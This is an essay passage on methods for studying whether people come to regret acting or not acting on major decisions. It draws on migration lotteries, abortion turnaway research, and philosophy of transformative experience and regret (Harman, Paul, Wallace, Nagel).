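The cheapest alternative is a diary study. Several hundred people could record a decision when they make it, then report every few months how often they think about it and how much they regret it. This would show whether regret over actions fades and regret over inactions grows, which the surveys can't. But it wouldn't show whether people are right to regret their decisions. Asking about a decision every few months might also keep a regret from fading, so some participants should answer only at the beginning and the end.

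Researchers can also match people who acted with similar people who didn't, for example by age, income and earlier happiness, but the two groups may still differ in ways the researchers can't see. The Tongan migration ballot let researchers measure this error by comparing matched results with those from a real lottery. McKenzie, Stillman and Gibson (2010), in *How important is selection?*, found that migrants were more skilled than people who had not applied, including in ways the data didn't capture. Methods that compared these two groups overstated the income gain from moving by 20% to 82%.

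The most accurate of these methods were a refined form of matching and a comparison of how each group's income had changed. Even these can mislead, and researchers seldom have a lottery to check them against. An error of this kind makes acting look better than it is, which would favour the outcome account.

Admission cut-offs come closer to random assignment. Applicants who score just above a university's pass mark should be almost the same as those just below it, so a difference in their later lives is probably due to admission. This works only if the cut-off keeps people out. In a study of abortion, Rocca and colleagues left out one clinic because all but one of the women it had turned away got an abortion elsewhere.

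The university only narrowly accepts or rejects applicants near a cut-off, but most of these applicants are keen to get in. Like the lotteries, this design therefore can't show whether hesitant people should apply.

It is also a poor way to study inaction regret. The Guttmacher Institute reports that 50% of women clinics had turned away for being past the time limit felt regret a week later, compared with 41% of those who had an abortion just within it. The women who were turned away, like the losers of the migration ballot, had been refused something they wanted, so the gap is not clear evidence of an inaction effect. Some may have regretted coming too late.

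### When acting changes what a person values

Even with enough participants, random assignment wouldn't solve the problem that a choice can change what people value. Suppose that, when Helen and Peter get their offers, both care twice as much about free time as about pay. The old job scores 5 out of 10 for pay and 7 for free time, while the new job scores 8 and 4. Helen moves, and after a few years among ambitious colleagues she cares twice as much about pay as about free time. Peter stays and keeps his old values.

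| | Old job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Free time counts double | 19 | 16 |
| Pay counts double | 17 | 20 |

Helen took the worse job, judged by the values she and Peter both held when they chose. But she thinks she was right to leave, just as Peter thinks he was right to stay. Neither feels regret or has misremembered anything.

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when being glad later is a reason to do something now. It often seems to be one. For example, someone who knows they will be glad tomorrow if they work tonight has a good reason to skip the cinema. This reasoning appears to rest on the general principle that if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be at least as well informed and as good a judge as you are now, you should have that preference now.

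Harman argues that the principle is false. A 14-year-old girl considering having a baby can predict that she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. That later preference will be reasonable, but she should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does. Her later preference depends on her love for a particular child, which she doesn't yet have when she decides.

Harman argues that the mother can accept that waiting would have been better and still reasonably prefer the life that includes her child, so her preference need not mean that love has distorted her judgement. The study should therefore ask people both which option would have left them better off and whether they wish they had chosen differently, because the answers may not match.

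If the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman's counterexample shows why we can't settle the matter by asking which choice would make her more glad. A mother of four who is only just coping knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad of it, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly satisfied that she was prudent. So if people who acted are more satisfied than people who held back, that alone doesn't prove that acting was better.

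The women whom clinics turned away show that this can happen. Over the next five years they became less negative about having been refused, and interviews suggest that bonding with the child was one reason. Yet the same project found that being turned away had harmed women's finances and physical health. Women on both sides of the time limit came to feel better about what had happened, even though their outcomes differed.

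According to Harman, being glad about a choice later is still usually a sign of having chosen well, because people are usually glad when things have gone better. Gladness stops being good evidence when people feel it because of misleading information, because they love someone the choice brought into their life, or because they can't identify with the person they would otherwise have become.

Approval is also more informative when people who act are glad they did and people who don't act regret it, because the two groups then at least agree on which option was better. Harman's examples don't count against inferring from this agreement that acting was better, and she leaves open whether that inference ever fails. Levitt's results lean toward this pattern, although many of the people who stayed also approved of their decision.

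### Preferences revealed or replaced

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach us something we could not have learned without them, and may change what we want. On this view, people choose rationally by imagining what each possible outcome would be like for them, giving it a value and weighting that value by the outcome's probability. They can't value parenthood this way if they can't imagine what it would be like.

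Villiger (2024), in a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, describes several replies. Some philosophers say people can rely on what parents tell them, or on values that don't depend on how an experience feels. Others say standard decision theory needs only a person's current preferences, so parenthood is just a very uncertain option. A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli also provides evidence against the claim that such experiences are unusually hard to foresee. It found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no less accurately than those about familiar ones.

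These replies help explain how someone could choose rationally beforehand, but not how a researcher should interpret approval afterwards. In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy argue that even a randomised experiment may not settle that question. They imagine researchers who have a vampire bite randomly chosen students. All the bitten students say that their lives are richer and that they would never go back. The experiment shows that the bite caused their approval, but we wouldn't conclude that they had wanted to be vampires all along.

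A more realistic example is an economics course that makes students more selfish. The course may have changed their values, or it may have helped them see what they already wanted. Both explanations predict the same difference between students who took the course and students who didn't, and the students may not know which is true. Paul and Healy add that if the course replaced the students' values, those who didn't take it no longer show, in the way the experiment requires, what those who took it would have been like without it.

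This is a serious problem for decision satisfaction as a measure. If people who change jobs because of the nudge approve of moving, the new jobs may have suited them from the start or may have changed what they wanted. The objection is much weaker against a finding that they earn more or are ill less often, because random assignment can establish those effects whether or not anyone's values have changed.

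### Attachments that rule out regret

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace similarly argues in *The View from Here* (2013) that being unable to regret a decision doesn't mean it was justified. In a précis of the book, Wallace (2016) describes "all-in" regret as a preference, all things considered, that the past had been different. People can't feel this about events without which someone they love would not exist.

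Wallace disagrees here with the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family and succeeds as an artist, and he thought this success could justify the painter's choice afterwards. Thomas Nagel's review in the London Review of Books, *The View from Here*, illustrates Wallace's view with the example of a friend who breaks a promise to drive you to the airport. If you miss your flight and it crashes, you can't regret that he failed to come, but he still should have kept his promise.

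Attachments of this kind may help explain why regret over actions fades. If Helen meets her husband at the new firm, she can't wholeheartedly wish she had stayed at the old one, however bad the new job is. Likewise, Peter can't wholeheartedly wish he had left the old firm if he met his wife there. But people may find it easier to trace a marriage back to something they did than to an offer they turned down. If so, regret over actions would disappear more often than regret over inaction, even when the results were equally bad. None of the studies described here tested this, but a study could do so by asking people each year what had come of their decision.

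Wallace argues that loving someone may commit us to accepting even a war that brought their ancestors together. Nagel finds this extravagant and doubts that attachments commit us to accepting events so far in the past. If Nagel is right, attachments rule out fewer regrets than Wallace believes, though they could still rule out regret over a recent change of job.

Wallace also allows for deep ambivalence, in which a person both affirms and regrets the same thing. In Nagel's example, a man loses the woman he loves, builds a good life with someone else and still wishes he had married the first woman. A single scale from "no regret" to "strong regret" can't record both feelings, so the study should let people report each one.

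### Which measures avoid the problem

Pay records and medical tests don't depend on what a person has come to value, but they may miss what the person cared about, such as having more free time rather than a higher income. Daily mood covers more of life and doesn't require people to judge their choice, but new values can still affect it, since Helen may now enjoy a pay rise that would once have meant little to her. Ratings of life as a whole are more vulnerable to changes in values, because people's standards can shift, as they seem to have done among the Tongan migrants. Regret and decision satisfaction are the most vulnerable. They are essential for studying how people experience their choices, but they can't be used to test which choice was better.

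The researchers could also score each person's results twice, using the values recorded before the decision and the values the person holds later. If acting leads to better results on both scores, the change in values doesn't affect the conclusion. If the two scores disagree, as they do for Helen, the researchers can't settle which one to use by collecting more data. They shouldn't automatically favor the earlier values, because Helen may not have known what she wanted until she moved.

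This disagreement should be rare for decisions that do little to change people's values, such as switching shares or taking a short course, and common for decisions like having a child. The researchers should therefore group decisions in advance by how much they are likely to change people's values, and report results for each group separately.
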